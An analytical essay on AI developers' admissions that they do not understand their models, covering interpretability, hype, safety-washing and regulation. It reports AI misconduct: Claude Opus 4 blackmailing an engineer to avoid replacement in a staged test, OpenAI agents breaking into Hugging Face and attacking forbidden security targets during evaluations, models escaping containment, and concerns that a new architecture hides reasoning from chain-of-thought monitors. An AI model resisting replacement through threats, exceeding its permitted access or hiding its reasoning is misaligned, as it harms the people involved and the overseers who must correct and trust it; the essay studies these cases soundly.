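# Admissions of ignorance about AI models: hype, safety-washing or candid warning?

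## What developers say they do not know about their models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote near the start of his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, has made similar remarks since at least January 2024. An admission of ignorance is a developer's public statement that it does not know how its model works, what the model can do or what the model will lead to. People disagree sharply about the purpose and effect of such admissions, partly because the same words can refer to different gaps in knowledge.

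Amodei wrote the sentence in a plea for interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. He wrote that outsiders are right to be alarmed by this lack of understanding, because it is almost unprecedented in the history of technology. He contrasted AI models with ordinary software, such as a food-delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. When an AI model summarises a financial document, no programmer chose its words, and Anthropic cannot tell "at a specific or precise level" why the model chose one word over another. Amodei was still hopeful. He thought recent advances had put the field on the right track, and he set a research goal for 2027 and asked governments for disclosure rules and export controls.

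Altman's best-known admission is narrower. On 30 May 2024, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed him by video link at a United Nations summit on AI in Geneva. Thompson recalled Altman saying that he would worry less about AI if people could understand what happens in a model down to a single neuron, and asked whether OpenAI had solved the problem. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman replied, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Thompson asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman answered that "we don't understand what's happening in your brain at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, yet we know that a person can follow rules and can explain a belief when asked. He added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely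 well characterized". He had also compared models with brains at Davos that January, in remarks that the World Economic Forum (2024) published.

Altman made his September 2026 statements in the two days before OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September he wrote on X that the launch was coming soon and that "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this." In the same post, which TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* (2026) quotes, he called for caution and told readers "We hope you enjoy our new model". The next day he told Mike Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*, that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the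 company's president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that he personally believed it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-like breadth of ability.

### How training produces a black box

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with a piece of text. Engineers write the recipe, but training sets the weights, which start out random.

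Training begins with a guessing game. A program takes a passage from the training data, say "The capital of France is", and runs it through the recipe, multiplying and adding at each step, until the result is a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) Suppose the true next word is "Paris" and the model gave it probability *p*. The program scores the error as L = −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* shrinks towards zero. Calculus then shows, for each weight *w*, whether a small increase or a small decrease would reduce the error, and the program nudges every weight accordingly:

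w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this step over trillions of words, and weights that began as random numbers come to produce fluent text. Later rounds of training use other scores, such as people's ratings of an answer or whether code passes its tests, but change the weights in much the same way.

Nobody decides what a particular weight is for. Amodei says the designers choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. He compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species, the water and the trellis, but not the position of each leaf. An engineer at the company can open the file and read that a weight is, for instance, 0.0173. The file doesn't record what that number contributes, and its effect depends on billions of other weights.

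Studying larger units, such as neurons, helps less than early interpretability researchers hoped. A neuron is a single value that the model computes from many inputs, and they hoped each one would represent one concept. Amodei recounts that Anthropic's researchers found a few such neurons in language models, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The explanation they settled on is superposition: a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Training rewards good predictions, whether or not each neuron has one clear meaning.

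A model is a black box to its makers in that they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its inner workings, even though they can inspect every part of it. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", and that understanding them should on the face of it be easier than understanding living things. Anthropic can measure every numerical value in Claude exactly, and as often as it likes, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but it lacks an account of what those values are doing. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) describes the programming that results from training as still "a bit of a mystery to engineers".

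### Four things that "we do not understand" can mean

One thing developers say they do not know is how a model produced a particular output. To find out, researchers would have to trace the steps inside the model. Amodei gives an example of a successful trace. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates an internal representation of Dallas, which triggers one of Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. An easier but less reliable method is to read the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. Astra appears to do less of this "thinking out loud", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), which would leave people with less evidence of how it reached an answer.

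Why training works at all is a separate question. Engineers know the update rule above completely, since they wrote it, but it is much less clear why training a system to guess the next word should enable it to write working software rather than merely memorise its data. Potts argues that AI urgently needs scientific theories. He disagrees with colleagues who regard the field as engineering and are content to be guided by results, comparing them to structural engineers who decide they can do without models of wind shear. A good theory of training would still not provide a complete trace of the Dallas answer, or vice versa.

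Developers may also not know what a model can do or will do. OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 shows how this ignorance arises and how testing can reduce it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release in August because it could not rule out that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests it then ran. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra did well on those too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then watched it break out of a hardened browser. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded, without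 needing to interpret the model's weights, that Astra met the critical threshold.

It is harder to test what a model *will* do. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. OpenAI then gave its models the hardest tasks from that evaluation to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. The earlier model GPT‑5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked these forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. This is good evidence about Astra in tests of this design, but weaker evidence about situations nobody thought to simulate. Ignorance of the mechanism matters here. Amodei argues that developers struggle to rule out a harmful behaviour when they cannot see what would cause it. But developers can often fix a behaviour once they notice it. Potts cites the extreme flattery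 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was visible in the model's conduct. OpenAI found the causes by ordinary analysis and fixed them by changing the later training and the standing instructions, as far as is publicly known without examining the model's internals.

The last gap concerns a model's effects on society more than its inner workings. Nobody knows what releasing a very capable model will do to labour markets, schools or warfare. Similarly, a person who understood every part of a petrol engine in 1900 could not have used that knowledge to predict the growth of suburbs.

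Judged by these distinctions, developers admit less in their famous statements than they seem to, and what they admit varies from one statement to the next. In context, Amodei's sentence is about how outputs arise, though he extends it to future behaviour when he writes of harmful actions that "we cannot meaningfully predict such behaviors". He does not say that training itself baffles him, and a footnote compares AI models to snowflakes and economies, which people understand in principle but not in detail. In Geneva, Altman conceded ignorance of how outputs arise but almost immediately denied ignorance of behaviour. Earlier in that interview he had made a milder concession about abilities, predicting that the next model would be "hugely better in some areas" and surprisingly little better in others. His line of 1 September 2026 is only about consequences, and would be just as true if researchers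 had already solved interpretability. He tied the vaguer phrase "unknown waters" to rapid progress and superhuman capabilities, so I read it as being about consequences and probably abilities, not mechanisms. OpenAI's caution in August was about abilities. None of these statements includes an admission that the company does not know why training works, which may be the deepest of the four gaps scientifically.

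Press coverage tends to conflate different admissions of ignorance. Inquirer's headline, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works*, is much broader than the admission Altman made in Geneva. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes his sentence about consequences to support a claim about mechanisms, that AI's makers "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it".

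### Ignorance and secrecy

A company may also withhold what it does know. As a rough test, if somebody at the company could answer a question by looking it up or asking a colleague, the public's ignorance comes from secrecy rather than the company's own ignorance. This applies to training data, architecture, the instructions a company gives its model and the results of its tests, and calls for transparency are calls to disclose them.

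In the Geneva interview, Altman could not have told Thompson what each neuron does. But Thompson also asked whether OpenAI had created massive amounts of synthetic data (text written by AI models) to train its next model. Altman said the company had generated lots of it for experiments, then moved on to the general problem of learning more from less data. He never gave a quantity or said what share would go into the new model, though OpenAI could have counted.

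Astra's design is a more recent case. The public learned from a report in The Information, not from OpenAI, that the model uses "recurrent depth". Manton Reece's *Astra* (2026) explains that the technique runs information through the same block of the network several times, so that more of the reasoning happens internally and less in English that people can inspect. On the day of the release, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that "we don't (yet?) know much about how the system actually works". Those words are close to Amodei's, but Marcus's "we" means outsiders, and OpenAI already had much of the information he wanted.

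The two conditions can reinforce each other. If the reports about recurrent depth are right, a design choice that OpenAI had not announced also made the model's reasoning harder for anyone to follow, including OpenAI. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disputed the alarm, conceding that monitoring a model's chain of thought is fragile and getting worse but attributing this to causes other than changes in architecture. According to Jeremy Kahn (2026) in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Pachocki also said that OpenAI is committed to keeping such reasoning interpretable. Whoever is right about Astra, a developer's design choices partly determine how well it understands its models.

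Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) is the standard account of why machine-learning systems are opaque to the people they affect. Burrell names three sources of opacity. First, companies and states keep some things secret on purpose, as OpenAI did with Astra's architecture. Second, most people lack the technical skill to understand what is public. OpenAI published its definition of a critical hacking ability, but a reader who has never heard of a "zero-day exploit" (an attack on a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about) learns little from it. Third, the way some systems learn and the scale at which they run make them too complex for anyone to follow. Burrell's example is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network does not divide the task into parts that a person would recognise.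 Publishing more would end the secrecy and teaching would help with the lack of skill, but only research can do much about complexity, which is the source of opacity that Amodei's sentence describes.

When a chief executive says "we do not understand it", listeners rarely learn what exactly is not understood, which leaves room for suspicion. Casey Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called the leading AI companies "lousy messengers" on safety but thought it foolish to ignore them. Critics say that talk of mystery is hype that leads people to believe the products are more capable than they are, and that pleading ignorance shields the companies from blame when the products do harm. They also accuse the companies of safety-washing, which means gaining a reputation for caution through words that make no product safer. Others hold that the admissions are true, and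 that the public needs to hear them from the people who have looked inside the models and could not explain what they found.

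## The view that mystery makes the products seem more powerful

Some critics think that AI companies benefit from admitting they cannot explain their own products. They argue that when engineers say they cannot understand a machine, listeners conclude that it must be extraordinarily capable. These critics accuse the companies of mystification, which means presenting a technology as more mysterious than it is, whether or not on purpose.

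### Enchanted determinism

*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) gives the most careful version of the argument, and it predates ChatGPT. It examines how people talk about deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. They first say that a system is more accurate than people at some task. Its makers then say that they cannot fully explain how it gets its results. Neither statement is remarkable alone, since a pocket calculator beats anyone at square roots, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked. Together, though, they make the system seem like a source of knowledge that is better than human judgement and that people cannot question. Anyone who wants to dispute a result is given an accuracy rate but no reasoning to challenge.

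"Enchanted" alludes to the sociologist Max Weber, who called the modern world disenchanted because its people believe they can "master all things by calculation". Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, yet the people who do it cannot explain the results and fall back on the language of magic. "Determinism" refers to what happens when institutions use such systems to sort people, for example by credit risk or by how likely they are to commit a crime while on bail. People tend to remain in the category they are assigned and have little chance to contest it.

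The admissions that Campolo and Crawford collect come mostly from researchers and mostly concern why training works, a question that Altman's remarks and Amodei's essay leave out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said of deep learning that "to a large extent, it's still a kind of magic". A technical paper from 2017 calls neural networks "astoundingly effective" and adds that nobody yet understands how or why they succeed. It would be odd to suspect these researchers of trying to increase sales, and Campolo and Crawford don't. They write that the discourse is "not reducible to marketing hype or journalistic license", and find it significant because experts, critics and the public all take part in it. Enchantment differs from ordinary hype, which covers for a product that falls short, because it depends on a product that succeeds, at least by its engineers' own measure.

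One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is AlphaGo, the program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like one that no human would play. Lee said he was "speechless". A Wired reporter called the move beautiful and wrote of machines with "moments of genius". Campolo and Crawford reply that AlphaGo had trained on a huge stock of earlier games and was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale that no human player could match. They are broadly right, but they go too far in saying that the program analysed every possible move. Go has far too many continuations for that, and AlphaGo's networks picked out a small number worth exploring.

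Their answer also explains less of the mystery than they suppose. Knowing that AlphaGo optimises does not explain why it preferred move 37 to the move an expert would have chosen. And the mystery does little harm in Go, because anyone can judge AlphaGo's skill by whether it wins.

The other case, a study of faces and sexual orientation, has no such scoreboard. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University took photographs from an American dating website whose users had stated their orientation. Software extracted the faces, and paid online workers filtered them to leave only white people. The researchers classed these people as men or women, and as gay or straight. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, which a simpler statistical model used to guess the person's orientation. The model was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and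 54% for human judges.

Wang and Kosinski found it hard to explain why their model did better. They suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than people can see, and that the results were consistent with a disputed theory about hormones before birth. Campolo and Crawford object that a correlation nobody can interpret has replaced a causal explanation. Their objection has merit, because the network could have used anything that differed between the groups' photographs, including how people groom themselves and pose when they choose a picture for a dating site. The network did better than some hired online workers, but that is weak evidence about what people in general can perceive, and it has no bearing on whether anyone should judge sexuality from a face.

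The percentages also make the classifier sound more powerful than it is. Suppose a classifier is right about 81% of gay men and 81% of straight men, and somebody runs it on 1,000 men, 50 of them gay. It will correctly flag about 41 gay men and wrongly flag about 180 straight men, so fewer than one in five of the men it flags will be gay. A reader who imagines a machine that sees what humans cannot is unlikely to work this out.

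Wang and Kosinski defended publishing their work by calling it a warning. They wrote that governments and companies seemed to be using such tools already, and that there was "an urgent need" to make policymakers and gay communities aware of the risk. They may well have been sincere, but the warning can persuade only readers who accept that the tool does what they report.

### Criti-hype and the sales pitch

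Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour quotes this definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). A critic who assumes a product is as powerful as claimed, and warns of that power in horror, helps advertise the product.

Vinsel mainly criticised other scholars. In a 2024 follow-up, which the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, he complained that academics who deplore the harms of technology tend to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, and neglect the technologies doing damage now. Other writers directed a similar suspicion at companies. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* cites Joseph Bernstein's observation that alarm about disinformation "supports Facebook's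 sales pitch", since a platform that can change how people vote would strongly appeal to advertisers. The same article quotes Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times, who thought OpenAI need not worry about scaring off customers when it was selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". Vice introduced a podcast with Vinsel by saying that people tell you a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

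The argument became prominent again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Seymour, a British socialist writer, asked why a company would let a senior employee say so in public. He answers that a machine capable of ending humanity is also worth a massive share of society's resources, and that the people who fear it most can present themselves as the ones who should build it. Their reasoning is that if conscientious people do not develop the technology, worse people will.

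Seymour writes in his essay that he doesn't "doubt" that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Leigh Phillips reports in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a reply published a day after the essay, that Seymour had been blunter in a post on X about the same events, calling such talk "a PR game". The essay's position is easier to defend, because a decade of consistent alarm, much of it from before there was anything to sell, is poor evidence of a publicity stunt.

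Seymour also thinks the extinction scenario rests on a confusion about goals. When researchers say that a language model has a goal, they are describing a regularity in its outputs, roughly as one might say a thermostat wants the room to be warm. The scenario then treats this goal as a real cause that can generate further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't remove the danger, because an agent with access to email or a company's servers can do damage through its outputs alone, whatever the right description of its inner life.

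Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, made the argument most concisely a few weeks later. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that the risks can be real and the warnings can still be advertising. Companies that hope for trillion-dollar share offerings, he says, need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone. He adds that the warnings are part of the sell "intentional or not". His claim is about what the warnings do for the speaker, not why the speaker makes them, so it could hold even if Coxon's warning was, as he insisted, "not a marketing stunt". But Serazio would still need some evidence that the warnings have the effect he describes.

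Much of this criticism comes from the left, but not everyone there finds it useful. Phillips grants that the industry has oversold many things, and that predictions of doom from overpopulation to the millennium bug came to nothing. But he points out that the moral of the boy who cried wolf is not that there are no wolves. He cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the later admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their own models had also escaped containment during tests. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, are also unsympathetic to the industry, but they think that calling things hype "falls woefully short" as an account of what AI companies are doing. Criti-hype was always a charge of exaggeration. As evidence accumulates that the models can do some of what the warnings describe, the charge has to be reduced to Serazio's claim that true statements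 can also help sell products.

Most of this debate concerns warnings of catastrophe, which are related to but different from admissions of ignorance. Anyone who warns that a product could kill everyone is explicitly claiming that it is powerful. The admission "we do not understand how it works" includes no such claim, so a critic who thinks admitting ignorance helps sell products has more to explain.

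### Salvaggio and the blackmail test

In *The Black Box Myth*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) accepts that there is a real black box, in the sense that nobody can follow how a model's billions of weights come to link one word with another. He even says that Amodei's sentence about not understanding "our own AI creations" is accurate in context. Cruder sceptics, such as the newsletter Today in Tabs, deny that AI is a black box at all on the grounds that it is a statistical model, but a statistical model can also be a black box.

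Salvaggio complains that the phrase's meaning shifts from arithmetic that is hard to trace to a mind whose reasons are hidden. In his example, from a 2025 book of interviews, Dwarkesh Patel asks Amodei why throwing "big blobs of compute" at enough data produces something intelligent. Amodei does admit here to not knowing why training works, replying that "we still don't have a satisfying explanation for it". Salvaggio objects that no such intelligence has appeared, so admitting ignorance about its cause lends credibility to something unproven. His objection is too quick, because models do improve as companies add data and computing power, and that improvement needs explaining whether or not one calls the result intelligence. But he is right that Patel's question assumed a large claim and that Amodei's modest answer left it unchallenged.

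His main example is a test that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025. According to the system card, the long safety report published with the model, researchers asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. Some emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a newer system, and others that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

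The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. The widely reported figure of 84% comes from a version in which the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement did not share those values. Anthropic says it built the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When it had other options, Opus 4 strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

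Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the result along with the news that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that, for the first time, it had rated a model at the third level of its four-point risk scale. Salvaggio cites another line from Axios' coverage, about the inner workings of "superhuman intelligence models". He thinks the drama came from the testers' script, which supplied a threat and a compromising secret. The model wrote text to fit that story, as it would if asked for a thriller. In his view, it made no moral decision, so there is no hidden moral reasoning to wonder at.

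As a check, Salvaggio offers a second test, in which the same model found signs of fraud in a trial of an invented drug and emailed the authorities. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, quotes the prompt, which told the model to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience. Salvaggio concludes that the model looked wicked in one test and virtuous in the other because it was following a script in both. The parallel is imperfect because the drug-trial prompt more or less asked for bold action, whereas nothing in the blackmail instructions suggested blackmail.

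Anthropic's later research supports much of this reading. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model treats the prompt as the start of "a dramatic story" and falls back on expectations from its training data, probably from science fiction, about how an AI behaves in such a story. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, a Claude model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles together with stories of AIs behaving well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". This confirms that Anthropic wanted to affect its audience, though the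 effect the employee describes is worry about risk, not admiration for the product.

But a staged test can reveal a real tendency, just as a crash test can show how a car will perform in an accident. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often than Anthropic's earlier models did, so the rate depends on the model as well as the prompt. The harm is the same even if the model is playing a part, as The Next Web (2026) points out. An agent that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account still sends real threats.

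Kutasov and colleagues regard the test as representative of "a much broader failure" in the model's training. Nearly all the examples that taught Claude to behave well had been conversations without the tools an agent uses to act. The Next Web reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test. That score is weak evidence that the problem was fixed in the first of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios built to resemble the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it almost never used blackmail but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios.

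It is less clear how far the result applies outside the test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Devoted researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, and took years to notice that they had been prompting the animals. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ask for control conditions and less talk of what models want or intend, because they take the risk seriously. The system card meets that standard fairly well. Anthropic varied the scenario, compared models, called the extreme behaviour "rare and difficult to elicit", and reported that it did not seem to reflect a tendency present in ordinary use. The company found no coherent hidden goals and did not think its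 concerns amounted to a major new risk.

The evidence partly supports Salvaggio. The cause of the blackmail was fairly mundane, and most of the strangeness came from the coverage. Anthropic got a long way towards finding the cause by changing the training data and watching what happened, without tracing the blackmail through the model's weights. But the model's tendency to blackmail was real, and calling the whole episode myth-making could deter companies from disclosing such findings. Fortune (2025) carried a comment that the proper word for Anthropic's disclosure was "transparent", along with the worry that a backlash would discourage other companies from being as open.

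### Ignorance without awe

Salvaggio concedes a central difficulty with the argument: "Without inspiring awe, a lack of control over a technology makes it a shoddy ..." A lift company would not win contracts by announcing that it could not explain why its lifts stop at the right floor. Ignorance about how a product works can add to its glamour only among people who already think the product is impressive.

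In some of Campolo and Crawford's own examples, the same ignorance does not make AI look impressive. Researchers made an image-recognition system mistake a panda for a gibbon, with high confidence, by changing the picture in ways too small for a person to see. Similar tricks might cause a self-driving car to misread a stop sign. Nobody called these mistakes genius, as people did move 37, although the mathematics behind them is about as hard to follow.

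The argument fits some admissions much better than others. It closely fits Altman's post of 1 September 2026, in which he described great capability and ignorance of the consequences in one sentence. He paired the two again in an interview the next day. The argument is a weaker fit for his remarks in Geneva in 2024, where he quickly added that OpenAI knew how its systems behave, as a company does when it fears that ignorance will make its work look shoddy.

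Even where the pairing is present, it is unclear how much the ignorance contributes. When a model finds and exploits software flaws that nobody knew about, as OpenAI's Astra did in testing, the performance is impressive without any mystery. An admission of ignorance might add the thought that, if the makers do not know how the model works, perhaps nobody can say where its abilities stop. An investor might pay for that possibility, because shares in a company with an uncertain future gain from extreme outcomes, but a hospital or a bank buying software wants it to do the same thing every time. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation "it can surely handle some work emails", but that does not follow, because a system capable of enormous damage can still make routine mistakes, such as sending the wrong attachment.

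Serazio's own research supports the same conclusion. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI shown organising a book club or helping to write a child's fan letter. The companies seem to want their products to look useful and familiar to ordinary users, so frightening claims are more likely aimed at investors and governments. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that companies like Anthropic issue warnings and then take in tens of billions of dollars. That sequence suggests the warnings may help raise money, but investors may have been paying for what the models could do, and might have paid more for models that their makers could explain. Only experiments on audiences can show whether talk of mystery changes what people believe.

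Salvaggio gives a reason to doubt that the companies want the mystery to last. He argues that the AI industry cannot grow unless it can control its models, because companies training on much the same data will otherwise struggle to make distinct products. He calls interpretability the industry's "Holy Grail". On his account, a company may profit from people's awe at its models while also spending money to understand how they work.

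## The view that admitted ignorance protects the companies

An admission of ignorance can help a company even if it impresses nobody, because it is hard to blame the people who built a system, or to write rules for them, if nobody could have known what it would do. Other critics accuse the companies of safety-washing, which means speaking frankly about danger and then carrying on as before. That complaint, too, could be justified even if nobody was in awe of AI.

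### Complexity as an excuse

People suspected companies of hiding behind complexity before ChatGPT existed. In 2016 the law professor Frank Pasquale wrote about Affirm, then a new lending company. When asked why the company had made a particular loan, its chief executive answered "I wouldn't know", but gave an assurance that the borrower was acceptable under its mathematical model.

Pasquale thought that the keenest opponents of regulation had a defence for every stage of an automated decision: the data was a trade secret, the processing was too complex for any human to understand, and the output was free expression. He called the argument from complexity the "sweet mystery of machine learning" approach to deflecting regulation. He replied that governments could regulate the use of these models even if nobody could explain how they worked. A government could forbid a lender to feed health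 records into its credit model, deny some licences to a bank that cannot tell customers how it reached a decision, and check whether the resulting loans put particular groups at a disadvantage. Affirm's own lawyer was already worried that its loans might do this. Although the company could not explain an individual loan, it could find out whom it was lending to in general.

### The fallacy of inscrutability

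Joshua Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, turned this kind of reply into a general argument. He was arguing against critics who said that some systems were impossible to understand and that nobody should use them for important decisions, and also against technologists who said they did not know why their algorithms did what they did. Kroll thinks both groups make a category error, because they treat opacity as a property of the software when it comes from the relation between the people who control a system and the people it affects. Somebody had reasons for deciding that the tool was good enough for the job, and a regulator can demand those reasons even if no one can trace the calculation.

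He distinguishes two ways of understanding a system, and borrows their names from logic. An intensional definition of a set gives a rule for belonging to it, such as "even numbers between 1 and 9", while an extensional definition lists the members: 2, 4, 6, 8. Understanding software intensionally means knowing what its designers built it to do, how they did it, and why they chose that design over the alternatives. In fields such as aviation, engineers write this down in an assurance case, a document meant to persuade a sceptical expert that the system works as it should. Understanding software extensionally means measuring its inputs, its outputs and its effects on people.

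One of Kroll's examples is COMPAS, a tool that American courts consult in decisions such as bail. It scores how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with what later happened and found that the tool wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll explains that this happened because the tool was designed so that a given score would mean the same risk for everybody, and arrest rates differed between the two groups.

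An invented example shows why. Suppose that in each group, 60% of the people a tool flags as high-risk are later re-arrested, and the tool flags 60% of those who will be re-arrested. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 500 will be re-arrested, it flags 500 and is wrong about 200, or 40% of the 500 who will not be re-arrested. In another group of 1,000, of whom 300 will be re-arrested, it flags 300 and is wrong about 120, or 17% of the remaining 700. ProPublica found the disparity by measuring outcomes, and people who know the tool's design can explain it. Neither step required anyone to follow the tool's internal workings.

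Kroll doubts that people would learn what they most need to know from such workings. He imagines a credit model that has learned to favor well-dressed applicants because they tend to repay their loans. A perfect trace would show how clothing entered the calculation, but it would not show what is wrong with using it, which is that nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and an applicant who learned of the rule could borrow a suit to qualify.

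Kroll writes that arguing that a system's effects are unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, yet the law holds them to a standard of care, and Kroll wants the same for software. He calls it "malpractice" for a company to use technology that is not adequate to the task. He accepts that a mistake alone is not malpractice, and that in 2018 hardly anyone had worked out what sufficiently responsible behaviour would be.

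Jenna Burrell had named complexity as a separate source of opacity. Kroll replies in a footnote that complexity is also a choice, since aircraft systems are complex and their makers still give robust guarantees of safety. The comparison makes language models seem better understood than they are, because aircraft engineers choose each part and can say what it is for, whereas nobody chose the weights of GPT-6 Astra.

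Kroll's argument is also easier to make with his examples because a credit score, an advertising system and a bail tool each have one job, so it is fairly clear what success would look like. An advertising company may not know why one person saw one advertisement, but it can count clicks. People use Claude or ChatGPT to fix code, draft a eulogy and ask about a rash, and no design document defines what counts as doing all of this well. "Predict the next word" describes how training began, but it is not a standard for judging the result. Success is also harder to measure. ProPublica could compare thousands of scores with thousands of outcomes of the same kind, but no auditor can do this for everything a user might type or an agent might try.

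Kroll's paper offers a partial answer, though he wrote it before such models were in wide use. He criticises people who apply learning methods to data without considering "to what ends the resulting system should function", and calls the resulting opacity a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness". OpenAI and Anthropic can't fairly be accused of laziness, since nobody knows how to build equally capable models that people could inspect. Kroll's reassurance that every system can be understood is therefore much weaker for general-purpose models, but his criticism that opacity is a choice still applies, because the companies chose to train and release them. If a company can't show that a model is fit for release, the difficulty of showing it doesn't excuse releasing the model.

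His original argument applies almost unchanged to companies that use a developer's model. An airline that uses a language model to answer questions about refunds can say what the system is for and check how often it is right. The airline's ability to run these checks could help the developer, which might reasonably say that the airline should have tested the system. It also gives the airline a reason to ask the developer for more than an admission of ignorance.

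Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, used Kroll's phrase against Amodei in 2025. Discussing Amodei's essay on interpretability with VentureBeat, he warned of the "fallacy of inscrutability", which the article describes as the idea that we cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless we fully understand its internals. He said that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. For example, a company can filter a model's finished answers without examining its internals. Kapoor also distinguished a model's capability from its power, which depends on the interfaces through which people let it act.

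Kroll uses the argument to deny companies an excuse, while Kapoor uses it to dispute Amodei's reason for alarm. Kapoor's use is harder to defend for the newest models. A filter catches what its designers thought to look for, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used routes that nobody had meant to give them. Kapoor is still right that much of a model's safety depends on things outside its weights, and that companies can act on those things now.

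### What the companies could disclose

Salvaggio puts the point in a sentence: "Interpretability is not transparency." His example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had promised an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. Salvaggio thinks that what arrived was a standard language model, and that its distinctive character came from one line in its system prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation. The line told Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who objects.)

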